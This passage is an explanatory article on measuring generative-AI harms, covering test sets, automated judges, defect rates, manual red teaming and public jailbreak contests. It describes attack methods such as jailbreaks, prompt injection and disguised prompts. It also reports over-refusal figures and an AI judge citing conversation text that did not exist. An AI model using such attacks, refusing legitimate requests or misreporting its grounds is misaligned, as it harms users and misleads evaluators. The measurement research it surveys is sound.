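# Automated test sets and manual testing for measuring harms from generative AI

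## What it means to measure a harm from a generative AI system

A generative AI system produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request, called a prompt. Most chatbots, the most familiar kind, run on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue a passage. Some of what these systems produce is harmful, and the people who build, buy or regulate them want to know how often that happens and whether the latest version is better or worse than the one before. Measuring a harm means answering those questions with a number that others can check.

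Testers usually look for hateful, sexual or violent content. They also look for demeaning text, which is more loosely defined. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, start from a definition that covers dehumanising or offensive associations and anything else that threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Testers also check for ungrounded claims and leaked copyrighted text. A claim is ungrounded when the system's sources do not support it. For the search chatbot in Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), those sources include web search results and the recent conversation. To test for copyright leaks, Magooda, Helyar and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms*, checked three language models for passages from songs, books and news. They also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a system's safety rules.

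### Why open-ended output is hard to test

A spam filter is a classifier that sorts each message into one of two categories, so it can go wrong in only two ways. To test it, someone runs it on a thousand messages that people have already labelled and counts the disagreements. But a chatbot asked for a joke about pensioners could give countless replies, some affectionate and some cruel, and nobody has labelled them in advance. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that designers leave these systems open-ended on purpose, which makes it hard to define precisely what to measure. The same prompt can also produce a different response each time.

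The harms themselves are also hard to define. In the Microsoft Research podcast interview *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach*, Wallach, who ran the measurement of harmful content for Microsoft's Bing Chat, explains that they are social phenomena, which can't be measured directly the way length can. People can often recognise an instance without being able to say what is wrong with it. Whether content is harmful also depends on context. She observes that a chatbot should not threaten violence, but it may describe violence when it recaps the plot of a film.

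*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how much people differ in judging harm. The researchers hired crowdworkers to provoke chatbots built by the AI company Anthropic, and deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered the concept complex and subjective. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 sampled conversations and rated how successfully the attacker had made the chatbot say something bad. Agreement among the attacker and the reviewers was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a scale on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Collapsing the five-point rating into a yes or no raised it only to 0.49. Some of that disagreement probably comes from the missing definition, which is a good reason to define harm before counting instances of it.

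### Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

In 2016 Microsoft took down a chatbot named Tay after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses the episode to show what testing before release can miss. A single racist tweet proved that Tay could produce one, but did not show whether it would do so once in ten conversations or once in a million.

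Red teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming method, uses that intent to distinguish it from ordinary use, where a bad response is an accident. Red teaming is good at showing that a failure exists, but the glossary in Microsoft's Bing document calls it "distinct from systematic measurement of harms", and the company's own red team agrees. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain that after a prompt has produced a harmful response, the tester still does not know how likely that prompt, or one like it, is to do so again, why it worked, or what else would work. People may also disagree about whether the response counts as harmful until someone has written a detailed policy. By contrast, engineers can usually reproduce a conventional security flaw, explain it and grade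 its severity.

Repeating a prompt can partly fill the first of these gaps. To look for gender bias in an image generator, Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote prompts that didn't specify anyone's gender, such as one that mentioned a secretary and a boss. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Fifty pictures give a rate for that one prompt, but they don't show how the generator would depict people in other jobs, such as a nurse and a surgeon.

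Calculating a system's rate of bad responses requires a defined set of cases as the denominator. Suppose a tester tries thirty prompts in an afternoon, drops unpromising lines of attack, follows up the promising ones and collects six bad responses. The rate of six in thirty applies to little beyond that afternoon's prompts, because a colleague with different hunches would have tried different ones. Microsoft explained that it went beyond red teaming for Bing because users would have "millions of different kinds of conversations" with the released product. Wallach describes the company's procedure as identify, measure, mitigate. A developer who skips measurement does not know how widespread the problem was and cannot tell whether the remedy worked.

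Measuring harms still depends on finding them, because a defined set of cases can include only harms that someone has already thought of. Ganguli and colleagues call the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded". Their crowdworkers never tried to extract malicious code, for example, although the models had been trained on code and might well have supplied it.

### A worked example: 14 responses out of 200

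A travel company might want to know how often its holiday-planning chatbot produces text that demeans older people. Its staff could write 200 prompts, some innocent, such as a request for resorts that would suit a couple in their seventies, and others meant to provoke demeaning text. They would then keep the list unchanged and run it in the same way on every version of the chatbot. A fixed collection of prompts used this way is called a test set, or a held-out test set if the company also keeps it from the people and processes that train the chatbot.

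The staff send each prompt once and pass the 200 responses to a judge, the automated scorer that marks each response as harmful or not. A judge may be a rule that matches forbidden words, a trained classifier, or a second language model that follows written guidelines. This judge flags 14 of the 200 responses, so the harm rate is 7%. Magooda and colleagues call the same quantity a defect rate. When the prompts are attacks, it is usually called the attack success rate, as in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

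The company has learned only that, on one run with the chatbot's current settings, this judge flagged 14 of these 200 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues would class that as a descriptive statement, and there is no reason to dispute it. A claim about prompts outside the set would be inferential, and a claim that the chatbot is safe, or safer than a rival's, would be evaluative. Both kinds of claim need support beyond the 7% figure.

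The share of customers who will see demeaning text may differ from 7%, because the staff chose prompts about age, whereas most customers ask about flights. If one conversation in a hundred touched on age, and the 200 prompts closely resembled those conversations, the share of all conversations affected would be nearer 0.07%. It could also be higher, since customers will think of things that the staff did not. Wallach and colleagues therefore want testers to specify the population they care about, and how they will sample from it, before they collect any responses. Even if the 200 prompts had been drawn at random from a much larger pool, sampling error would put the rate for the whole pool anywhere between about 4% and 11%.

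The judge flagging 14 responses also doesn't mean that 14 were demeaning. Suppose that people reread all 200 and decide that four of the flagged responses were harmless and that the judge missed six demeaning ones among the other 186. The true count is then 16, or 8%, which is close to the judge's count only because the two kinds of error happen to nearly cancel.

A result of 0% would need the same caution. Magooda and colleagues interpret 0% to mean only that the system failed none of the tests in the current set, and they treat all such rates as relative. The 7% is most useful as a baseline. If the company changes the chatbot's instructions, reruns the same 200 prompts with the same judge and gets 3%, it has some evidence that the change helped with the problems those prompts represent.

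The quality of that evidence depends partly on reliability, the extent to which repeating a measurement in the same way gives the same result. A fall to six flags would be worth noticing if three runs on an unchanged chatbot had produced 14, 13 and 15, but not if they had produced 14, 5 and 22. Some of this variation comes from the chatbot, which chooses its words partly at random, and some may come from the judge. Magooda and colleagues found that a language model scoring the same response twice sometimes gave it different scores. They had the model score each response several times, for example five or seven, and took the most common verdict, which takes correspondingly more computing.

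Validity is the extent to which a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure, and repeating a measurement does not make it valid. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise, and a judge that applied it would return the same verdict every time, but the resulting harm rate would have nothing to do with safety. Real mistakes are harder to spot. The travel company might define demeaning text as text that compares older people to animals, objects or diseases, but omit slurs. Its 7% would then be repeatable but would leave out some of the crudest cases. Magooda and colleagues warn that a badly designed test runs as smoothly as a good one, so nothing in the output would reveal the omission.

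### Who writes the prompts and who scores the responses

A test involves at least two jobs, and either people or machines can do each of them, so a test can be partly manual and partly automated.

People did both in the Anthropic experiment. The 324 crowdworkers wrote their own side of the conversation in 38,961 attacks, and at the end of each one they rated their success from 0 to 4. (The researchers scored the same conversations by machine as well, so even this case is not pure.)

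In one comparison, Perez and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind used human prompts with a machine judge. They took 2,598 opening questions from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, an existing collection written by people paid to provoke chatbots. They put the questions to a DeepMind chatbot, and a classifier trained to detect offensive language labelled the replies.

In the main part of their study, the researchers used a language model to write the questions as well. They gave it little more than the opening of a list of questions to ask someone, let it continue, and collected half a million questions. The classifier marked 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive.

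The remaining combination, machine-written conversations that people score, was a stage in the work on Bing Chat. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, and a conversational program played the user by following them. Microsoft then adapted its labelling guidelines so that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, could score conversations, and revised them until the model's labels agreed substantially with human ones. With templates, a test can also be partly written by people and partly generated. In one example from Microsoft Research, people wrote a question with blanks for an ethnic group and an insult, which were filled from word lists.

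Who writes the test questions affects which failures a test can find. In the DeepMind study, 36% of the human-written questions were offensive, compared with 2.3% of the half-million questions that the language model generated from a simple instruction. People often attacked the chatbot directly, while the model mostly generated ordinary questions, some of which still drew offensive replies. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two methods complement each other.

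They also trained the question-writing model by rewarding it for every offensive reply it provoked. One version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The chatbot and the classifier had not changed, so the rate rose from 3.7% to over 40% because the prompts were different. Neither figure measures how offensive the chatbot is in general.

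In everyday usage, manual testing means that people both write the prompts and judge the responses, usually choosing each prompt in light of the last response. In an automated test, a machine judges the responses to a fixed set of prompts or simulated conversations, regardless of who or what wrote them. Microsoft's *Measure potential harms*, a training page for developers, recommends testing a small set manually first, to make sure that the scoring criteria are clear and give consistent results, and then automating.

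### How the practice developed

Testing began by hand, and before 2022 researchers mostly wrote their test cases themselves or assembled them from templates. In 2021, a group led by Bartolo trained a model to write test cases from about 50,000 human examples, and in February 2022 Perez and colleagues introduced a way to do it without those examples. That summer, Microsoft's internal ethics committee rapidly reviewed an early GPT-4, and some reviewers noticed that the model showed promise at recognising harmful content. When the company decided to build GPT-4 into Bing, Wallach's team had just spent eight months on a framework for measuring unfair treatment of social groups, and the team extended it to cover open-ended conversation and other harmful content. Bing Chat appeared in February 2023. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), listed both measurements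 and work with outside experts among its safety preparations. In a set of voluntary commitments that July, Microsoft (2023) promised to test its systems with "red-teaming and systematic measurement techniques". In October, Magooda and colleagues presented a framework that generalised the automated method. Since then, red teaming and measurement have become less distinct. Red teaming used to yield mainly descriptions of weaknesses, but Chouldechova and colleagues report that it increasingly yields success rates, which people use to rank systems, often on evidence that doesn't support the comparison.

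## What manual testing finds and why its results are hard to compare

People usually test a system by hand to find failures, and they can look wherever they like. This lets them find problems that nobody had thought to list, but it also makes one team's success rate hard to compare with another's.

### How a manual exercise runs

The organisers first decide what to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose team had tested more than 100 products at Microsoft by October 2024, recommend starting from the damage a product could do and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. Organisers can narrow the search by considering what the product can do and where people will use it. A small model with only rudimentary knowledge of chemical weapons may not need testing for advice on making them. The same model can do more damage summarising patient records than helping someone write fiction.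 The travel company from the earlier example might decide to look for unsafe advice to older travellers as well as text that demeans them.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a workforce of testers made up of company employees, outside experts, crowdworkers, specialist firms and volunteers. Employees understand the technology but may have little training in languages, law or ethics, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. For GPT-4, OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts, mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms.

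Each tester then talks to the system in a role, perhaps as a scammer or an ordinary customer, and chooses each new prompt based on the last response. Someone testing the travel chatbot might ask for a walking holiday for a father of 80. If the chatbot offers a coach tour instead, the tester might mention that the father runs marathons and see whether the chatbot still treats him as too frail.

When a response looks harmful, the tester records it in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. Microsoft's team notes the system tested, the kind of user the tester was imitating, the steps taken, the weakness that made the failure possible and the likely impact. Someone must also judge how serious the response is. The team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for conversations with people in distress. The guidelines set out scenarios to try, give examples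 of acceptable and risky behaviour, and group potential harms by severity.

The exercise ends with a report to the people who can change the product. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams devise the remedies. The teams may repeat this cycle until the system withstands a wide range of attacks, as the company did with its Phi-3 language models.

### What people find that a fixed list misses

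A more capable model may bring new kinds of harm. Microsoft's red team wanted to know whether recent language models were persuasive enough to be useful to criminals, so it connected one to speech software and built a working demonstration of an automated scammer that could speak with its victim. A list of prompts about hateful or sexual text would not have covered this, though such a finding can later become the basis of a new test set.

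Testers can also play people who mean no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user runs into it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, yet most research assumes an attacker. In one of their case studies, testers played people in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one or intended self-harm, in long conversations with chatbots. The same reply may sound kind in one such conversation and chilling in another, and the testers could ask themselves how it would feel to receive it.

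In Microsoft's experience, a language model works well as a judge for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but it is less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, so the team called in experts to assess those responses. The team also expects that testers will have to redefine some harms for different political and cultural settings, which translating a list of prompts would not do. When the team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, Microsoft's English-only safety training transferred surprisingly well to the other three languages. The team does not know whether that holds for languages with less training text.

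These lessons come from one company's experience, and the paper describes cases but doesn't count what testers found that a test set missed. Studies that used both people and fixed prompts to test similar systems provide stronger evidence. Ganguli and colleagues had earlier found that showing a language model 14 examples of good conversation made it much less toxic on a fixed set of prompts. But when crowdworkers attacked such a model, they provoked it about as easily as one that had seen a single example. The researchers suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than the crowdworkers.

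*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the system will read, such as an email. For most of the defences, the original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero. In an online contest with more than 500 participants, people broke every scenario the researchers set, while a fixed collection of attacks broke none. Automated attacks tuned to each defence also worked, mostly more than 90% of the time. The advantage over a fixed list therefore seems to come from adapting to the defence, which people do naturally and automated attacks can be tuned to do.

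### Two teams and two systems

Suppose that team A breaks system 1 in 40 of 200 attempts, and team B breaks system 2 in 10 of 200. If the attempts were independent, the gap between their success rates, 20% and 5%, would be too large to attribute to chance. But team A may be better at breaking systems, so we can't conclude from these rates that system 1 is four times as easy to break.

A simple model shows why the numbers cannot settle this. Treat each success rate as the weakness of the system multiplied by the skill of the team. Dividing 20% by 5% then gives:

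(weakness of system 1 ÷ weakness of system 2) × (skill of team A ÷ skill of team B) = 4

This equation has two unknown ratios, so it has infinitely many solutions. The table gives three, with the number of successes each team would have had in 200 attempts on the system it never tested.

| Possible explanation | A on system 1 (observed) | B on system 2 (observed) | A on system 2 | B on system 1 |
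|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams equally skilled, system 1 four times as weak | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Systems equally weak, team A four times as skilled | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| System 2 twice as weak, team A eight times as skilled | 40 | 10 | 80 | 5 |

In the bottom row, the system that scored better is actually the worse of the two. If each team made 2,000 attempts, the observed rates would be more precise, but the last two columns would be just as uncertain. To fill them in, both teams would have to test both systems. Because people improve with practice, the teams would also have to start on different systems.

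"Skill" here also includes effort and strategy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measurement, compares two ways to spend 50 hours on testing. In one, 50 testers each spend an hour trying many kinds of attack. In the other, five experts each spend ten hours on a single kind. The larger group would cover more kinds of attack, while the experts would produce the harder attacks needed to tell strong systems apart. The two groups would therefore have different success rates even on the same system.

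The 200 attempts are not independent either, because testers choose each prompt based on what has already worked. Team A might find one weakness and exploit it 40 times with small changes of wording. Team B might change the subject after every success and find ten different weaknesses, so it would have found more problems to fix despite its lower success rate. The teams may also count attempts and successes differently. One might count every message as an attempt while the other counts every conversation, or one might count a tactless joke as a success while the other counts only open abuse.

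### The Anthropic experiment of 2022

Careful design can make manual test results somewhat easier to compare, as Ganguli and colleagues showed. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to four types of chatbot in three sizes, without telling them which one they were testing. Each worker wrote a short description of the planned attack and then chatted, usually for one to four turns. At every turn the chatbot offered two responses and the worker picked the more harmful one, which gave the worker twice as many chances to catch a failure.

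Even so, about 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, and some were much more effective than others. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed, and a few reused one sentence, swapping in the names of different groups. Because the researchers had spread the workers across the chatbots, they could fit a statistical model that allowed for each worker's ability, and their main results held. No such adjustment is possible when comparing teams A and B, because each team saw only one system.

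The results still depended on who or what did the scoring. The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successes, and by their ratings larger chatbots were no harder to provoke than smaller ones. By an automated scorer's ratings, however, one type of chatbot, which developers had trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless, became harder to provoke as it grew larger. This difference is hard to interpret because the training had rewarded those chatbots for high scores from the same kind of scorer. Human reviewers did not provide a firm standard either. Their agreement on a yes-or-no verdict was 0.49 on Fleiss's kappa, and it rose to only 0.55 when the attacker's own rating was left out.

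### The DEF CON exercise of 2023

In August 2023, visitors to the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas tested language models from several leading companies. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House, described the event as the first public one of its kind. The organisers made it easy for people without programming knowledge to take part, and Gillespie and colleagues credit them with bringing in a wider range of people than most company red teams have.

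According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations on 21 challenges. The challenges included extracting a hidden credit card number, making a model get a sum wrong, and making it excuse human rights violations. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, a news summary, reports that contestants had 50 minutes and picked their own tasks, and that a panel of seven people scored the entries.

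Contestants submitted 6,384 conversations that they believed had succeeded, and the panel accepted 2,702, which is 42% of the submissions and 15% of all the conversations. The slides also give a figure of 45.39% without explaining it; it may be an average across contestants or challenges. None of these figures is a harm rate for a model, because the contestants chose which tasks to try and which conversations to submit. They had 2,350 conversations about the credit card but only 191 about models that overcorrect in their treatment of minority groups. The overall total also counts every accepted conversation equally, whether it contains a wrong sum or an excuse for honour killings.

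The mix of tasks can greatly change an overall success rate. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day public contest with 217 active players and 11 challenges. About 98% of the players solved the introductory challenge and about 34% solved the final one. Adding a few more easy challenges would have raised the average solve rate, even with the same systems and players.

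DEF CON held a second exercise in 2024. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the exercise's greater attention to process and rigour "a step in the right direction".

### People and automated attackers on the same tasks

Security contests avoid much of the argument about what counts as harm, because the organisers hide a code inside a system and a contestant either extracts it or does not. This makes it easier to compare people with automated attackers. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) did so in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, using records from a platform run by their company, Dreadnode. The data cover 1,674 users and 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. Users solved 47.6% of the challenges they worked on by hand and 69.5% of those for which they automated at least part of the work.

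That gap does not show that automated testing works better, because users chose for themselves whether to automate, and those who write a program are probably more skilled or persistent than those who give up after five messages. More than half of the automated group had also worked partly by hand. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, but some of that difference comes from how the researchers sorted the sessions. They began by labelling any session of ten or fewer requests as manual and any session of more than 1,000 as automated. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge another selection bias, which is that people seldom automate a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes. It also affects their finding that successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 for automated ones.

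The choice of denominator affects the results even more. Only 1.97% of all attempts on the platform succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. Both figures describe the same people attacking the same systems, yet the systems would look much stronger in a report that gave only the first figure than in one that gave only the second.

*Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, scores both human and automated attackers out of 45 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The human testers worked on only 42 of the pairs, and the researchers counted the other three as failures, so the testers could not have scored above 93%.

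Nasr and colleagues report part of their contest's results as counts instead of rates. People found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on another. Those counts do not show which defence is weaker unless people tried equally hard against both. The researchers warn that their results are not necessarily comparable across defences and note that some human testers are stronger than others.

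Comparisons between versions are more convincing when the testers come from one pool. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), which tests training data meant to teach a model whose instructions to put first, 127 paid workers attacked three versions of a system. They succeeded 36.2% of the time against the original GPT-5-Mini, 11.7% after the extra training, and 7.1% when a monitor also checked the output. Workers shared bounties, usually of $510, for successful attacks and made more attempts per task against the two protected versions, so a lack of effort cannot explain the lower success rates.

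These exercises mostly involve getting a model to reveal secrets or disobey instructions. They don't show whether people or machines are better at finding demeaning text or bad advice to someone in distress, where people may disagree about what counts as a success.

### What it costs, and who bears the cost

Ganguli and colleagues spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers for their 38,961 attacks, or about $1.50 each. They estimate that engineers' time and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Much of the spending on people recurs with each new version of a model, because testers need new conversations with it to adapt their attacks. Microsoft had too many products to test entirely by hand, so its red team built PyRIT, a free tool that generates prompts, runs attacks and scores responses.

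Manual testing can also harm the testers. Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, consider it quite reliable when done well, but point out that reading harmful content wears testers down. The burden is heaviest on people from historically marginalised groups, whose experience makes them especially good at recognising such content. Gillespie and colleagues compare the work with content moderation, which has left some moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. Red teamers may also have to imagine being a harasser or a trafficker and write what that person would write. This can cause moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own moral code. Gillespie and colleagues' essay draws mainly on research about moderators, because few studies have looked at red teamers.

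To protect workers, Anthropic's researchers warned them about the content, let attackers choose their own topics, and encouraged breaks. The reviewers, who read other people's attacks, could preview a conversation and skip it, and earned at least $20 an hour however many they read. In a survey, reviewers rated how upset the work made them at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and some wrote that they enjoyed it. This is mildly reassuring, but the survey was optional and drew only 49 responses from 15 people, and those who disliked the work may not have replied. Gillespie and colleagues make a similar point about events whose organisers assumed all was well because nobody visited the on-call therapists. People may stay away because of stigma or because they do not know that help is available.

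Automation could spare people some of this exposure. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that it will remove the need for human judgement and worry that it could make the remaining testers less visible and divert money from their support. Jindal and colleagues present their automated system as a way to relieve testers, but they needed three safety experts to assess conversations by hand before they could trust its scoring.

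## How an automated harm test runs from prompt to harm rate

Teams A and B could not determine which system was weaker because neither had tested the other's. An automated test avoids that problem by giving every system the same cases and the same judge. Magooda and colleagues described an early general design for such a test in 2023. They did not claim that it was final or the best, but the basic plan has lasted, and Microsoft's evaluation service for developers still reports an overall defect rate.

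### One case from start to finish

For each harm, human experts first write templates, lists of details to fill the templates' blanks, and scoring guidelines. A template is a set of instructions for a language model that plays the user. In one example from Magooda and colleagues, the model plays someone searching the web with a chatbot, mentions having read about a topic, and asks for more information in later turns. The blanks are for the person's name, the chatbot's name and the topic, which might be a football schedule or a 2007 pickup truck.

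The travel company could write a template to test for text that demeans older people. The simulated user, who is organising a group tour, might complain that "[passenger group] slow everyone down" and then ask for a joke to put in the invitation. Filling the blank with "passengers over 75" produces one case. Combining ten descriptions of older people with five kinds of trip would produce 50 cases.

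The simulated user sends its complaint, the company's chatbot answers, and the simulated user writes its next message in response. Magooda and colleagues treat the system under test as a black box that only has to accept and return text, so the same template can test a bare language model or a finished product with all its filters. Suppose the chatbot eventually offers a joke comparing the older passengers to lost luggage. The whole conversation then becomes one sample.

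Another language model acts as the judge. Its guidelines contain a definition of the harm, some scored examples and a rule for what counts as a defect. The judge writes out its reasoning and a score, and a program extracts the score from the text. On a severity scale from 1 to 10, the experts might decide that anything scoring 7 or more is a defect. If the lost-luggage joke scores 7, it counts. The last step is a division:

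defect rate = number of samples that count as defects ÷ total number of samples

In the earlier example, 14 defects in 200 conversations give a rate of 7%. It can be unclear, however, whether a score exactly at the threshold counts as a defect. Magooda and colleagues count a severity of 7 or more in their worked example, but their printed formula counts only scores above the threshold. Microsoft's later documentation also counts only instances that "surpass" it. If five of the company's 14 conversations scored exactly 7, the rate would be 7% under the first rule and 4.5% under the second. The choice of threshold is partly a policy decision for the organisation. A site that sells school trips might reasonably count a severity of 4 as a defect.

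### Checking the judge against people

Before relying on the judge, developers compare its scores with people's. Magooda and colleagues described such a check for groundedness. They gave the system under test a question and some documents, and told it to answer only from the documents. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning that the answer followed from the documents, and people scored 266 examples on the same scale. GPT-4's score matched the human score exactly 60% of the time, was within one point 80.5% of the time, and was within two points 93.6% of the time.

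The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because two scorers who picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random would be within two points of each other 76% of the time. They would match exactly only 20% of the time, so 60% is much better than guessing, but GPT-4 still differed from the people on 40% of examples. Magooda and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and point out that nobody can say what level of agreement is acceptable without knowing how often people agree with each other.

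A defect rate depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls on. If a company counted scores of 1 and 2 as ungrounded, a disagreement between 2 and 3 would affect the rate, but one between 4 and 5 would not. Both count as one-point differences in the agreement percentages.

The guidelines assign a 5 to answers that follow from the documents and a 1 to answers that the documents contradict. A weakness is that the judge may give any score from 1 to 5 when the documents neither support nor contradict an answer. Invented details that the documents never mention are also ungrounded, but with a low threshold many of them could go uncounted.

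To reduce inconsistent scoring, Magooda and colleagues took a majority vote over several runs. Voting makes the judge's verdicts more consistent, but it also makes errors more likely on responses that the judge usually misreads. If the judge is right 80% of the time on a given response, and its errors are independent, a majority of five runs will be right 94% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only 32% of the time.

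### Three models on the same cases

Magooda and colleagues then compared three language models, which they left unnamed. GPT-4 played both the user and the judge. These are some of the defect rates:

| Test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent content | 17.7% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Hateful or unfair content | 14.9% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Sexual content | 1.37% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Leaking songs | 45.8% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
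| Leaking books | 2.75% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Leaking news | 9.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Jailbreaks that made the model reveal its guidelines | 79.4% | 51.5% | 53% |

The clearest difference was in songs, which Model 1 leaked far more often than the other two models. Magooda and colleagues concluded that Models 2 and 3 leaked less copyrighted material and might be more suitable for products. That is true of songs and news, but Model 1 leaked books only half as often as the others, so a company building a reading app might prefer it.

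Models 2 and 3 had identical rates for songs, books and news. The researchers thought this might mean that their test cases needed expanding or improving to reveal differences between the two. They gave no sample sizes, so the small differences in the rates for violent and hateful content may be due to chance.

Like the travel company's 7%, these rates apply only to the cases in the test. The 45.8% does not mean that nearly half of ordinary questions about music would produce stolen lyrics, and a result of 0% would not have shown that the model never leaks them. Magooda and colleagues advise treating their measured amount of harmful content as a lower bound, on the grounds that missing a harm probably does more damage than raising a false alarm. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the judge misses harms more often than it raises false alarms. They had seen GPT-4 justify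 a score by citing parts of a conversation that did not exist.

### What the arguments for automation depend on

Magooda and colleagues wanted measurement to keep pace with the release of new models. For each harm, experts first have to prepare templates and guidelines and check the judge's decisions against people's. A developer can then rerun the test without human annotators. The method saves time through these reruns, so if a company will test a harm only once, it may be quicker to have someone read 200 conversations.

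Computing costs also add up. Scoring 200 conversations seven times each takes 1,400 calls to the judge, on top of the calls that produced the conversations. Jindal and colleagues, whose SAGE framework also uses simulated users, ran 6,300 conversations with seven models. They used a machine with eight graphics processors for a week and spent about $75 on calls to OpenAI's GPT-4o. That is much less per conversation than Anthropic's researchers paid crowdworkers, although the $75 excludes the cost of the machine. Jindal and colleagues still list cost as a limitation, and it was largely why they repeated the test on only one model.

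Automation can also produce far more cases than people could write. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a language model that Thomson Reuters developed mainly for professional work in law, tax and journalism. They tested it and four other models on 11,167 cases each. The suite is less varied than its size suggests, because only 3,867 of the cases are separate prompts, and one language model, GLM-5.2, wrote 2,590 of those. The other 7,300 cases are variants of the separate prompts. Some wrap a prompt in a stock jailbreak, and others disguise it, for example by replacing letters with digits.

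Uneven numbers of cases can also distort the overall pass rate. The suite has 4,190 cases about harmful content and misuse but only 450 about fairness and political viewpoints, so the first group affects the rate about nine times as much. Chen and colleagues also report each category separately, so a reader can see where a model failed.

The argument from identical cases applies fully to a suite like this one, in which every model receives exactly the same words. It applies less fully to Magooda and colleagues' design. The templates are the same for every system, but the conversations diverge after the first message because the simulated user responds to what the system wrote. The comparison is fair only if the same language model plays that user each time. For this reason, Chen and colleagues used one simulated-user model with every system in a separate test of customer-service tasks.

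The settings of the system under test can change results a great deal, even with identical prompts. When Chen and colleagues had the models reason before answering and adjusted the other settings to suit, Thomson's pass rate rose from 90.17% to 93.35%, while DeepSeek-V4 Pro's fell from 88.90% to 81.11%. Claims about a model's performance therefore have to include the settings used.

Perhaps the best argument for automation is that it can catch regressions, which are new faults that appear when a system is changed. Microsoft's *Evaluating content safety in your .NET AI applications* (2025) explains that developers can add safety checks to the automated tests they already run. Chen and colleagues' results show how useful this can be. Their starting model, Qwen3.5-397B, which anyone can download, passed 93.55% of the cases with reasoning switched off. Snowdon, a version with retrained values,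 passed only 78.82%, with the largest drop on the reliability of information. Thomson, which also started from the Qwen model, passed 90.17%, so it failed about 50% more cases than the original. A tester who read 50 responses from each would expect about three failures from Qwen and five from Thomson, a difference too small to notice.

A test can detect a regression only if the harm rate changes by more than the test's ordinary variation. Jindal and colleagues ran GPT-4o twice from the same opening prompts and got defect rates of 5.70% and 6.03%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge must also stay the same. If its supplier updates it between runs, the rate may change even though the chatbot has not. The test can detect regressions only in behaviour that its cases cover.

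Developers can compare remedies in the same way, by running the cases with and without a new filter or instruction. But a chatbot that refused every request would have a defect rate of zero, so Jindal and colleagues also counted refusals. Llama-2 13B, a model from Meta, produced harmful content in 2.57% of conversations but refused to engage in 50.17%. The figures for GPT-4o were 5.70% and 17.21%. The researchers multiplied the share of conversations without harm by the share without refusal, which gave GPT-4o 78% and Llama-2 13B 49%.

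This index penalises refusals, even though the opening prompts were meant to provoke harm and refusing was often the right response. Prompts chosen specifically to test refusals are a better measure. Chen and colleagues included 450 that check whether a model balances helping and refusing correctly. Snowdon passed all 450 with reasoning switched off, but failed a fifth of the suite as a whole.

### How realistic simulated users are

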